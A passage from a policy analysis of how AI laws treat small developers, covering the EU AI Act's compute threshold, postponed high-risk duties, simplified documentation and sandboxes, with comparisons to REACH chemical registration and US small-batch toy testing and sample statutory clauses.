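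As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a small provider notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, or of the Commission designating a small provider's model as one. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because the Commission doesn't have to announce individual notifications. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would settle the question, but no list seems to be available yet. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists small European developers such as Pleias as signatories alongside Google and OpenAI, but a company can sign without having a model in the upper tier, and the Commission says that the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

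### Is 10^25 the right line?

The threshold hasn't changed either. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Bertuzzi wrote that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models were expected to cross it within months.

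This supports the complaint that the EU's design burdens small laboratories. A company that spends $7 million on a training run now takes on duties that lawmakers wrote with the largest developers in mind. If its safety framework costs the illustrative $600,000 a year, that equals about 9 per cent of the cost of the run, compared with less than 1 per cent for the 25-person company's $70 million run. The model may also be quite ordinary by the time it is released, because the most advanced models keep improving.

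A company can rebut the presumption, and the rebuttal seems designed for models well behind the frontier. But the company has to prove its point, probably with expensive tests, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that officials should seldom accept it. If most models above the line are ordinary, either officials will have to accept rebuttals routinely or the line will have to move.

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the change, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. However, the Commission has no deadline for using this power, and it may hesitate because companies want stable rules.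 A drafter who copies the power should add a deadline for each review and require the Commission, or its equivalent, to publish its reasons if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

The notification duty covers any model with high-impact capabilities, including efficient models, such as distilled ones, that critics say the 10^25 threshold misses. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, so a provider below it must also notify if its model matches the most advanced ones. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so it doesn't become outdated as a fixed number does.

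In practice a company that hasn't tested its model can easily miss this duty. The Commission can designate the model, but it has to know about it first. Published benchmark results will alert it to models that companies want to promote, but not to a specialised model that a small team releases quietly, or to one from a company that doesn't publish its results.

Because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, it can address both complaints. It could raise the presumption to 10^26, sparing most small laboratories, and designate the few efficient models that deserve the upper tier. Doing this without keeping the notice at 10^25 would be a mistake, because the presumption also makes companies identify themselves. The act ties the notice and the expensive duties to the same number. A drafter starting afresh should separate them, requiring the notice at the lower number and the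 framework at the higher one.

### Scoring the design

| Test of the path to oversight | Model above 10^25 operations | Model below 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The authority knows the developer exists | Yes, if the company plans to release the model in the EU: notice within two weeks | Partly: the company publishes a training summary, but in practice it rarely has to notify anyone |
| It hears of incidents | Yes: a duty to report, with fines for silence | No duty. Whistleblowers and companies that build on the model can write to the AI Office |
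| It can demand information | Yes, including access to the model and its source code | Yes for documents. It can test the model if the documents are not enough |
| It can impose fuller duties without a new law | The fuller duties already apply, and the Commission can also restrict or recall the model | Yes: by designating the model or lowering the threshold |

Above the line, the 25-person company passes all four tests, whereas it fails at least one in each of the three states. Its size doesn't affect what officials can find out about it, and the relief it gets changes only how it complies.

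For models below the threshold, the Commission can demand documents from any provider and impose the full set of duties by decision, but it receives no routine reports showing which providers need attention. Companies that build on a model may notice a dangerous ability before officials do, so their right to complain matters more here than for well-known models.

The least burdensome improvement would be to require a short notice from any provider whose training passes 10^24 operations. The Commission can change thresholds, but it may not have the power to create a new duty, so the EU would probably have to amend the act. A legislature still drafting its law could include the notice from the start.

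## Delaying the date on which duties apply

The EU's duties for general-purpose models already apply, but the July 2026 amendments postponed most of its duties for high-risk AI systems. A drafter can delay a duty by setting one later date for everyone, setting later dates for smaller firms, or giving each firm a grace period that starts when it first qualifies.

Delaying a duty doesn't by itself make compliance cheaper. A safety framework that would cost the 25-person company $600,000 a year in 2027 will cost about the same in 2029 unless something changes. A delay is easiest to defend when the drafter can name what will be ready by the new date, such as a technical standard, a staffed authority or a supply of trained auditors.

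### One later date for everyone

A clause of this type might read:

> Sections 10 to 20 (risk management, testing and documentation) apply from 1 January 2029. Sections 5 and 6 (registration and incident reports) apply from 1 January 2027. A system first supplied before 1 January 2029 must comply with sections 10 to 20 by 1 January 2031.

The EU's amendment resembles the first sentence but lacks the second and has only part of the third. It moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

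The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain that the national authorities, the arrangements for outside assessment, and the detailed standards for meeting the act's general requirements were all late. Lawmakers feared that keeping the old date would raise costs sharply. These reasons and the new dates apply to firms of any size.

In a joint opinion on the draft in January, the EU's two data protection bodies worried about the effect on fundamental rights. They also doubted that the draft's movable deadline would give companies legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. AZOP's *EDPB*, a summary by the Croatian data protection authority, reports that they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. The final act has fixed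 dates, but it postponed the main high-risk duties together.

### A product that never comes under the rules

A start date also needs a rule for products already on sale. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the duties do not apply to a high-risk system that reached the market before they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment tied this cut-off to the new start dates, so postponing the duties also increased the number of systems that may never be subject to them.

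Suppose a ten-person company sells software that sorts job applications. It supplies its first customer, a supermarket chain, on 15 November 2027, 17 days before the duties for recruitment software begin. In 2028 the company sells the same version to 300 more employers, and it is still selling that version in 2035. It never has to write the technical documentation or set up the risk management that the act requires.

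The later sales are exempt because a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union applies the exemption to a "type and model" of system. Once the company has lawfully supplied one unit, it can supply others of the same design without new obligations or certification. The article covers "operators", a term that includes users, so the 301 employers are exempt from their duties too. A rival that launches an identical product on 3 December 2027 has to comply in full.

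The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve its product. If the company found that the software marked down applicants with career breaks, rebuilding the scoring method might count as a significant change and trigger every duty at once. The article doesn't define "significant change", and the act's definition of "substantial modification" relies partly on comparison with an initial conformity assessment, which this software never had. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply, as would the AI Act's bans on certain practices.

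The recruitment company's product has no final compliance date, but if the software were intended for public authorities, the company would have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changed. According to Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 similarly must comply by 2 August 2027. The European Union's final act required providers of text- or image-generating systems already on sale to mark the output as artificial by 2 December 2026, whereas the draft would have given them until February 2027.

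### Later dates for smaller firms

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to compile a dossier on its properties and register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Tens of thousands of substances were already on sale when the law passed. Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) staggered their registration deadlines according to how much of each substance a company made or imported per year.

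| Registration required from | Yearly volume per company | Lower volumes for hazardous substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more | 1 tonne for substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm; 100 tonnes for those very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects |
| 1 June 2013 | 100 tonnes or more | None |
| 1 June 2018 | 1 tonne or more | None |

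A small firm that made three tonnes of an ordinary dye a year had until 2018 to register it. If the dye was a recognised carcinogen, the firm had the same 2010 deadline as the largest producers. A volume threshold applied to any company that had reached it "at least once" after 1 June 2007, so a firm couldn't get a later date by cutting production just before a deadline.

A company could use these dates only if it pre-registered. Article 28 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* required it to submit the substance's name, its own name and address, a contact person, the expected registration deadline and the volume band between 1 June and 1 December 2008. ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008) states that companies that missed this window had to stop making or importing the substance until they had submitted a full dossier. A firm that first reached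 a tonne after the window closed could still pre-register within six months of doing so, if at least a year remained before its registration deadline.

Under this rule, a chemical company that did not identify itself lost the delay and could not lawfully keep selling, so companies had a reason to come forward. The voluntary registration scheme for American drug compounders gives only some of them such a reason. Officials would still have had to catch a chemical company that kept selling without identifying itself.

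Pre-registration required so little of companies that they overused it. The European Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 submissions, according to Chemistry World. ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008) reported about 2.75 million, from 65,000 companies. It also noted that most of the information arrived at the very end of the window and that some of it concerned items that didn't need registration. Only about 13,000 companies registered anything in the following decade, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final* (2018). Many of the others had presumably pre-registered as a precaution.

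A register of frontier developers would avoid most of this clutter, because few companies use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A drafter could also make the notice lapse after a year unless the developer renews it.

### What the last REACH deadline brought in

By the final deadline, 5,435 companies had submitted 33,363 dossiers, according to ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018). ECHA had accepted 32,515 of them by the end of August. They covered 10,708 substances, 7,462 of them registered for the first time. Companies handling larger volumes had already registered the rest, and the law's data-sharing arrangements let later registrants use existing data. For those substances, the delay probably did make compliance cheaper.

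The number of new substances was much lower than forecast. The Food Packaging Forum relays a claim that ECHA had predicted 25,000 for that deadline alone. *Registration post 2018* (Braunschweiler, 2018), a presentation by an ECHA scientist, confirms that registrations and substances both fell short of the forecast, though the totals for all three deadlines came closer. Some firms may have stopped selling low-volume chemicals, some may have broken the law, and the forecast may have been wrong. The 2008 list should have helped ECHA tell which explanations were right, but it contained far too many names.

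The delay also went mostly to large companies. Firms with SME status made 16 per cent of the completed registrations for the 2018 deadline, which covered the smallest volumes. In 2013 they had made 1,731 of 9,030, or 19 per cent, according to ECHA. A multinational that makes five tonnes of a speciality chemical gets the same extra time as a family firm that makes the same amount. This is reasonable for chemicals, since volume limits how many people a substance can reach. A drafter who wants to help small firms has to add a test of the firm's size.

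For frontier models, a clause that borrows from REACH might read:

> A frontier developer shall publish a safety framework by 1 January 2028. A developer that has never had gross revenue above $500 million in a calendar year has until 1 January 2029 to do so if it gives the Office its name, address, a contact person and its estimated training compute within 30 days of starting to train its first frontier model. The extension ends 60 days after the Office finds that one of the developer's models has a capability listed in Schedule 1.

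If the 25 people begin training in February 2027, their notice is due by early March and their framework 22 months later. If they miss the notice deadline, the framework is due a year earlier. A developer that was already training when the act took effect would need a separate 30-day notice period starting on that date.

The last sentence of the clause serves the same purpose as REACH's rule for hazardous substances, though less reliably. European law had already classified many dangerous chemicals by 2006, whereas officials would have to test each model, so the act must also give them access to it. A chemical also had the same properties in 2018 as in 2010, but the 25 people could finish five successive four-month training runs before January 2029, so a delay as long as REACH's would be reckless here.

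### A grace period that starts with the firm

Illinois uses a grace period for its audits. A large frontier developer must begin retaining an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A general version might read:

> A developer shall retain an independent auditor within 90 days of first becoming a large frontier developer, and shall send the Office the auditor's first report within one year of that day. A developer and its affiliates may use the 90 days only once.

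If the 25-person company takes in $2 billion during 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and has until 31 March to hire an auditor. But the Illinois General Assembly gave new large developers no extra time for the safety framework or the disclosure statement, so the company needs both on 1 January.

This is less harsh than it sounds, because with steady sales the company would pass $500 million around the end of March 2027 and have nine months to prepare. The delay in a revenue test makes it harder for officials to find dangerous developers, but here it serves as an informal grace period. A rich company training its first frontier model gets no grace period, though it can plan for the duties before training starts.

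A developer can hire an auditor only if a qualified one is available. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. It advises developers below the thresholds to track their growth and prepare early. The Illinois clause sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so the version above adds one.

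The act as a whole phases in sensibly. Most provisions take effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Large developers therefore have to identify themselves and report incidents before they have to produce the expensive framework and audit.

### What officials can see during the wait

| Test of the path to oversight | EU high-risk systems | REACH | Illinois audits |
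|---|---|---|---|
| The authority knows the developer exists | Probably not before the start date | Yes, if the firm claimed the delay | Yes for large developers, through the disclosure statement |
| It hears of incidents | Probably not before the start date | Pre-registration required no such reports | Yes: the duty starts in 2027 |
| It can demand information | Little, since the documents aren't yet due | Little: a contact name, but no dossier yet | Partly: summaries of internal risk from 2027, but no audit report yet |
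| It can impose fuller duties without a new law | Yes, on the start date; for older private-sector systems, only if the design changes | Yes, by date, volume and hazard | Yes, when the grace period ends |

The EU scores worst because the provisions it postponed include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The duties to register a high-risk system and report serious incidents are in parts of the act that nominally apply already, but without those rules they probably bind nobody until December 2027. Lawmakers could have kept the classification rules and these two light duties in force, since registering a system or reporting a death doesn't require a finished technical standard.

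### Moved dates and early launches

The EU's postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. Companies that had put off complying saved money that others had already spent to be ready on time, so both groups may reasonably wait next time. Under the recitals, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time" so that further delays aren't necessary, but nothing happens automatically if it fails. A long timetable also gives opponents time to act. A court struck down the FDA's rule on laboratory tests in the first year of its four-year phase-in.

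REACH kept its 2018 date partly by dealing with hard cases one at a time. In 477 cases, about 1.4 per cent of the total, companies submitted incomplete dossiers by the deadline, usually because test data weren't ready, and officials gave them more time to supply the missing information. Case-by-case extensions wouldn't have been enough for the AI Act, because the missing standards affected every provider at once. When standards are late, a drafter could let companies comply by any reasonable documented method until a standard exists. The drafter could also let the authority postpone the date once, by at most six months and with published reasons, though six months is still longer than one of the 25-person company's training runs.

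Delays can also encourage companies to launch products early. Under the EU's rule, selling one unit on 1 December 2027 protects every later sale of the same design, so a company with a half-tested product has a strong reason to find one customer by then. Nobody can yet say how many companies will do this. The rush to pre-register chemicals suggests that companies will hurry to claim relief when doing so is easy, though launching a product takes much more work than filling in a form.

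An end date for older systems, like the one for public authorities, would remove most of the reward. A drafter could also limit the exemption to products already on sale when the legislature published the law. Anyone who launched later would have known the rules and could have designed the product to meet them.

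## Keeping the duty but simplifying documents and testing

Simplified compliance is meant to lower the cost of compliance, while a delay only postpones it. How much a shorter form saves a small firm depends on how much of that cost is paperwork. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, paperwork appears to be the smaller part of the cost, based on the available figures.

### What one high-risk system costs

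The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation and run a quality management system, the written procedures a firm follows to keep its product compliant. Most published cost figures come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission. It estimates that a firm starting from nothing would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 on a quality management system and the assessment of one product, and another €71,400 a year on upkeep. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts documentation and information duties together at only about €8,000 per system.

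If the ten-person company that sells software for sorting job applications has €1.5 million in yearly sales, the documents would cost about 0.5 per cent of that amount. A new quality management system would cost 13 to 22 per cent to set up, and then nearly 5 per cent every year to maintain.

The highest estimate in the debate, up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm, came from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a report for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from CEPS, the institute that led the original study, suggests that he added a year's upkeep to the top of the set-up range. CEPS also thinks he reached the €31 billion by applying a 17 per cent compliance cost to all spending on AI. The study had assumed that only about 10 per cent of systems would be high-risk, and that only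 firms meeting none of the requirements already would pay the full 17 per cent. Limiting the calculation to high-risk systems would alone cut the total to about €3 billion.

The €400,000 figure remained in use after the reply. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, changed "up to" to "at least" and calculated that the cost would cut an average SME's profit by 40 per cent, assuming €10 million in turnover and a 10 per cent margin. That could be true for one year, but in later years upkeep would cost about 7 per cent of the same profit.

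The more important disagreement is about how many firms would have to set up quality management from scratch. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left quality management out of their impact assessment because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. Tech Monitor quotes a similar reply, that Mueller's figure came from the medical devices sector and described a "truly exceptional case". This is convincing for a medical device company, since product-safety law already requires such procedures, but less so for the recruitment company, which has probably never needed them. For small software firms that product law has never covered, the higher range seems a fair guide.

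The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a later estimate by the German AI Association of a yearly operating cost of €300,000, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. The association represents companies that would pay these costs. Nobody can yet check any of the estimates against experience, because the duties don't start until December 2027.

### A saving of €2,000

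When the Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, its staff assumed that simpler documents would cut the €8,000 by a quarter, saving a small mid-cap €2,000 per system. They multiplied this by 1,250 companies to get €2.5 million a year. The document gives no source for the assumed 25% cut.

The number of companies also looks wrong. The staff started with 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU, of which 41 per cent use AI. They assumed that a third of those also develop it and that the act's requirements apply to 10 per cent of the developers. That gives about 520 companies, which would save about €1 million.

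Even the higher figure is less than 1 per cent of the €297 million to €433 million that the staff expected the AI amendments to save each year. Nearly all the rest came from delaying the high-risk duties and from removing a duty to train staff in using AI. Removing the training duty accounted for about €223 million. eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* attributed €225 million a year to simplified documentation, but that figure is the sum of the training and documentation savings.

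The staff did not estimate the savings from simpler quality management, though they expected it to help about 7,000 more firms. If it cut the set-up cost by a tenth, a firm with no quality management system would save between €19,300 and €33,000, at least nine times what the shorter documents would save. A drafter who wants to reduce costs should therefore spend more effort on simplifying the quality management procedures than on shortening the documentation form.

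The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided" and warns that negative effects could outweigh the savings. The error in the company count supports the first complaint. According to the European Union's proposal, the Commission didn't carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. That reason would be weak for a law that changed what small firms have to prove.

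### What the amended act allows

The relief now also covers small mid-caps. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these firms tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork. Lawmakers also wanted to ease the transition for firms that outgrow SME status and become subject to the rules for large companies. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, had argued that abrupt changes of this kind discourage companies from growing inside the EU.

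The limits of 750 staff and €150 million turnover are a compromise. The Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce explains that the Commission wanted a category broad enough for companies with room to grow, but without the larger mid-caps, whose problems are different. The category isn't specific to AI, and the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) accompanied proposals to extend SME relief in laws such as those on data protection and batteries.

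Article 11 requires the documents to cover at least the elements listed in Annex IV, such as the system's design, training data and test results. The Commission must create a simplified form for SMEs and small mid-caps that covers the same elements. Notified bodies, the outside assessors, can't reject the form, but they can ask for more evidence because the documentation must still demonstrate that the system complies.

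Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, currently need an outside assessor, so most providers will never deal with one. The recruitment company will fill in the form, check its own work and keep the file in case an official asks for it.

Article 17 lets any provider fit its quality management to its size, and the amendment specifically names SMEs and small mid-caps. The same paragraph requires every provider to keep the rigour and level of protection that the act demands. In the ten-person company, one engineer could both approve design changes and log complaints, jobs that a large firm might give to separate departments, but the company would still have to log every complaint.

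Article 63 goes further by letting SMEs meet certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way, which only microenterprises (roughly, firms with fewer than ten staff) could do before. The Commission must write guidelines that identify these elements. An SME loses this option if it has partner or linked enterprises. Under the EU's definition, a company that holds 25 per cent of the firm usually counts as a partner, with exceptions for investors such as venture capital funds. A start-up with ten staff that sells a 30 per cent stake to a large software company would lose the option even if its staff and sales stayed the same. Small mid-caps don't get this relief, although the Commission had earlier promised guidelines for them too, in a list that the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reproduces.

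For most infringements, Article 99 sets a reduced maximum fine for SMEs and small mid-caps of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined at most €3 million. For practices that the act bans outright, such as certain kinds of manipulation, the limits are 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million, and the lower limit applies to SMEs but the higher applies to small mid-caps.

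The cap on fines may be too low to deter the smallest firms. The recruitment company's maximum fine for ignoring quality management would be 3 per cent of its €1.5 million turnover, or €45,000, which is less than the cost of maintaining a quality management system for one year. On the study's figures, any SME with a turnover below about €6.4 million would risk a fine smaller than the lowest set-up cost. A drafter who copies the cap should therefore also copy the authorities' power to take an AI system off the market.

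### A form nobody can fill in yet

The 2024 act already required the Commission to create a documentation form for small firms. As of early December 2026, neither the form nor the guidelines on simplified quality management appears to be public. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the guidelines were planned for 2026.

The amended act sets no deadline for either. It does set deadlines for other help, including a template for monitoring systems after sale, due by 2 September 2027, and guidelines on overlaps with product law, due a month earlier. A firm that wants to simplify its documents must use the official form, so until the form appears it has to write the full version. The recruitment company has a year left. If the form appears in October 2027, the company will probably have paid for the full version already.

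### One answer at two lengths

Annex IV asks for the procedures a provider used to test its system, including the test data, the measures of accuracy, any potentially discriminatory effects, and signed test reports. The recruitment company's full answer, with invented figures, might read:

> The company tested the software on 4,000 applications made to three retail employers from 2024 to 2026. It had used none of them in training. Half came from women and 600 from people with a career break of more than a year. Two recruiters who had not seen the scores drew up their own shortlists. They agreed with the software on 3,640 applications (91 per cent). The software shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women. It shortlisted 17 per cent of people with a career break and 31 per cent of the others. The company has not tested applications for senior posts or in languages other than English.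 The six signed test reports and the logs are attached.

A shortened answer might read:

> The company tested the software on 4,000 past applications. The software's decisions matched the recruiters' on 91 per cent of them, and it shortlisted 30 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women. The head of engineering holds the test reports.

The short version keeps the size of the test, the headline accuracy, one comparison between groups and the location of the evidence. It omits the method, the limits of the test and the result for people with career breaks, which was the only sign of a serious fault. An official reading it would have little reason to ask for the reports.

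The omission is hard to punish because nothing in the short version is false. If the company knew a group's results were bad, leaving that group out would be hard to reconcile with the duty to demonstrate compliance, but the company could argue that it had summarised in good faith.

The short form also saved the company very little. Writing the longer paragraph might take an extra hour, while gathering the applications and paying two recruiters to read them could take weeks. A better short form would include the question "Which group of people had the worst result, and what was it?" The company would then have to write "career break: 17 per cent shortlisted, against 31 per cent". To answer, it would have to compare the groups, which a company in a hurry might otherwise skip.

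### Toys made in small batches

Since 2012, the United States has let small makers of children's products do less testing. Normally, an outside laboratory must test such a product before its maker can sell it. If a laboratory charged $1,000, for example, the test would add $10 to the price of each wooden train in a run of 100, but 10 cents in a run of 10,000.

To qualify for relief, a maker must meet two limits. For 2026, its revenue from consumer products in 2025 must have been no more than $1,480,296, up from $1 million when the scheme began, and it must have made no more than 7,500 units of the product concerned. Revenue from companies under common control counts towards the limit. The maker attests that it meets both limits and registers with the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which publishes a list of registered makers. Retailers can check the list to catch false claims,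 according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party*. The maker puts its registration number on the product's safety certificate to show that it didn't need an outside test.

The relief depends on the hazard. Every maker, whatever its size, must use an agency-accepted laboratory to test products under the rules that the agency calls Group A. These rules cover lead in paint, small parts that a child could choke on, cribs, pacifiers, metal jewellery, and durable infant products such as walkers. For Group B, which includes the flammability of clothing and certain chemicals in plastic, a registered maker can skip the outside test. In Compliance's *CPSC launches registry for small batch children’s manufacturers* notes that the maker must still meet every safety standard and certify that it does. For example, a registered maker who sews 200 cotton dresses doesn't need a laboratory to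 test their flammability, but the dresses must still meet the flammability standard.

To keep out small sellers of mass-produced goods, the registry also accepts an importer only if the foreign manufacturer is within both limits too, as CPSC explains. The AI Act has no such rule. A five-person firm that puts its own name on a large company's recruitment system becomes the system's provider and may use the short form. The amendments help by requiring the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance.

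Unlike the American rule, the AI Act doesn't vary its relief by hazard, so a small maker of face-recognition software gets the same short form as the recruitment company. It also doesn't limit relief by how many people a system affects. A maker of 7,500 toys can harm roughly that many children. If the recruitment company's 301 customers each received 2,000 applications a year, a system run by ten staff would help decide on about 600,000 people. A drafter can fix this second gap by ending the relief when a system affects more than a set number of people a year.

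### What small firms still want, and what a short form can hide

ACT (2026) welcomed the final amendments, but the group had wanted templates and practical tools and got mostly changes to the legal text. It complained that the amendments did not change the rules for general-purpose models, which leaves small developers of such models with little beyond the modest relief in the code of practice. It also said that bringing one high-risk product into compliance still costs hundreds of thousands of euros, which is consistent with the Commission's own numbers if the firm has no quality management system.

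ACT also expects a shortage of assessors. The amendments let existing assessors of regulated products check the AI in those products for 18 months, until January 2028. After that, the assessors need a designation under the AI Act, but the duties for such products don't begin until August 2028. A shorter form may not reduce assessment fees much. BSI (2025), a certification company, charges €2,390 a day to assess a quality management system, and the number of days depends on the firm's staff, the maturity of its procedures and the number of its AI systems. A small firm therefore already pays for fewer days.

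Other critics complain more about repetition than length. In *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), the European AI Forum objected on behalf of start-ups to "duplicate documentation and assessments" under overlapping digital laws. The amendments partly address this by letting the Commission lift AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and by treating some systems that meet the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule. This kind of relief helps firms of every size, and it is safer than a short form because officials lose no information when a company stops submitting it twice.

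The main objection to simplified compliance is that it hides defects, particularly when it omits testing. Richardson, reporting on the toy registry for the promotional products trade, quotes a warning that "you cannot ensure compliance without using testing as part of the compliance program". A maker who skips laboratory tests may not know that a plastic contains a banned chemical. The American rule allows this risk for some hazards but not for those in Group A, which seems the right approach.

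The objection to simplification is weaker when only the documents are simplified. A company can bury a bad result in a 200-page file just as it can omit one from a half-page form, and an official with a hundred files to read may prefer the form. But the objection still applies if the form lets the company choose which results to report, or if nobody keeps the underlying records.

### How much officials can still see

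| Test of the path to oversight | EU short form | US small batch rule |
|---|---|---|
| The authority knows the developer exists | Yes for most listed uses, such as recruitment, which providers of any size must register. Less certain for AI inside regulated products | Yes: a maker must register to get the relief |
| It hears of incidents | Yes: small firms have the same duty to report serious incidents | Yes: small makers have the same duty to report dangerous products |
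| It can demand information | Yes: the file at any time, and the evidence behind it | Yes: the certificate and its basis |
| It can impose fuller duties without a new law | Partly: relief ends when the firm outgrows the size limits, but officials can't refuse the form to one worrying system | Partly: relief ends when sales or output pass the limits, and Group A never gets it |

Simplifying documents and testing gives officials less detail but keeps them in contact with the company. Even a provider that decides its system in a listed area isn't high-risk must submit a shorter registration entry and keep a written assessment that authorities can request.

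The AI Office has stronger powers over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the 25-person company sold a recruitment tool based on its model, it would have to report serious incidents to the Office. The Office's inspectors could enter the company's premises, copy its records and order it to give access to the system. The company could decline a simple request for information, but it would have to comply with a formal decision requiring the information. None of these powers depends on the company's size.

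For a frontier law, a drafter could combine the European form with the American hazard list:

> A developer with fewer than 250 staff may document its safety tests on the Office's short form if it has registered with the Office. The form must require the worst result for each hazard in Schedule 1. An evaluator accepted by the Office must carry out the tests for hazards in Part A of that Schedule, whatever the developer's size. The developer must keep all test records for five years and supply them within ten days of a request. The Office may withdraw the use of the form for any model by a decision that gives reasons. Until the Office publishes the form, the developer may use any clear format that covers the same points.

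Part A would include tests for help with biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. The 25-person company would pay an outside evaluator for those tests and could run the others itself. If a result worried the Office, it could require full documentation for that model within days, which the European rule doesn't allow. The clause would save the company less than a short form for everything, since the outside tests are probably the expensive part. But a company that has spent $70 million on a training run can afford them, and officials most need an outside check on these results.

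## Offering a regulatory sandbox

A short form helps a company that already knows what the law requires, but one that isn't sure may get more from a regulatory sandbox, where it can ask officials questions while it tests its system. The idea dates from 2016, when the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for new financial technology. The AI Act now requires every EU member state to have an AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. A country can also share one with its neighbours.

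### From application to exit

Suppose the ten-person recruitment company wants to replace the scoring method that marked down applicants with career breaks. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) sets out the steps the company would follow. The draft was still under discussion when the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), commented on it in March, and no final version appears to be public as of early December 2026.

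The company first fills in a form about itself and its project. A product already on sale qualifies only if the company is about to modify it substantially. A new scoring method would probably count as a substantial modification. Officials then consider whether the company needs the sandbox, how much they would learn from the project, and the project's novelty, maturity, public benefit and commercial prospects. They must answer within three months, and a rejected company can appeal.

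Next, the developer and the regulator agree on a sandbox plan. It states the objectives, an end date, the legal duties the project will examine and the safeguards against harm. If the project uses personal data, the data protection authority joins the supervision. The plan must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents only if officials consider one necessary. Drafters should not leave that choice to officials.

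The plan can include tests on real people. The company might run the new scoring method at two supermarket chains, with recruiters still making the decisions. Article 60 would also let it run this test outside a sandbox if it had an approved test plan. In many countries, approval would be automatic if officials didn't answer within 30 days. The company would have to register the test, get each applicant's informed consent and make sure that recruiters could disregard the software's recommendations. The test could last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The July 2026 amendments extended the Article 60 option to AI in products such as medical devices.

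During the project, officials keep records and can ask for more information. If they find a serious risk that the company can't reduce, they can suspend or end the test, and must tell the AI Office.

After leaving the sandbox, the company can ask for written proof of what it did there, and within two months it receives an exit report on the results, the legal questions settled and any serious incidents. Other authorities and outside assessors must count these documents in the company's favour. But leaving the sandbox isn't an approval, so the company still has to show that its software complies. If it applied on 1 September 2027, heard back on 1 December and tested from January to June, it would have the report by the end of August 2028.

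Under the amended act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, the Commission can read an exit report only if the company agrees, which limits the report's use to other officials.

### What the company is spared

The AI Act's duties still apply in the European sandbox, but a participant that keeps to its plan and follows official guidance in good faith can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act. The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance.

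The recruitment company would gain little from this protection, since its maximum fine for most breaches is €45,000. It would join a sandbox mainly for the advice and the exit report. The 25-person company, with a maximum of €15 million, could gain more. Article 57 bars fines for infringements "of this Regulation", which might include the duties on models, but the sandboxes are for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. A drafter should therefore list the duties that the protection covers.

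Participants remain liable for any damage their tests cause. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports criticism that this may deter developers from joining. It may, but without liability an injured person would bear the cost of someone else's experiment. Developers could buy insurance, and a drafter worried about small firms could include a subsidy for it.

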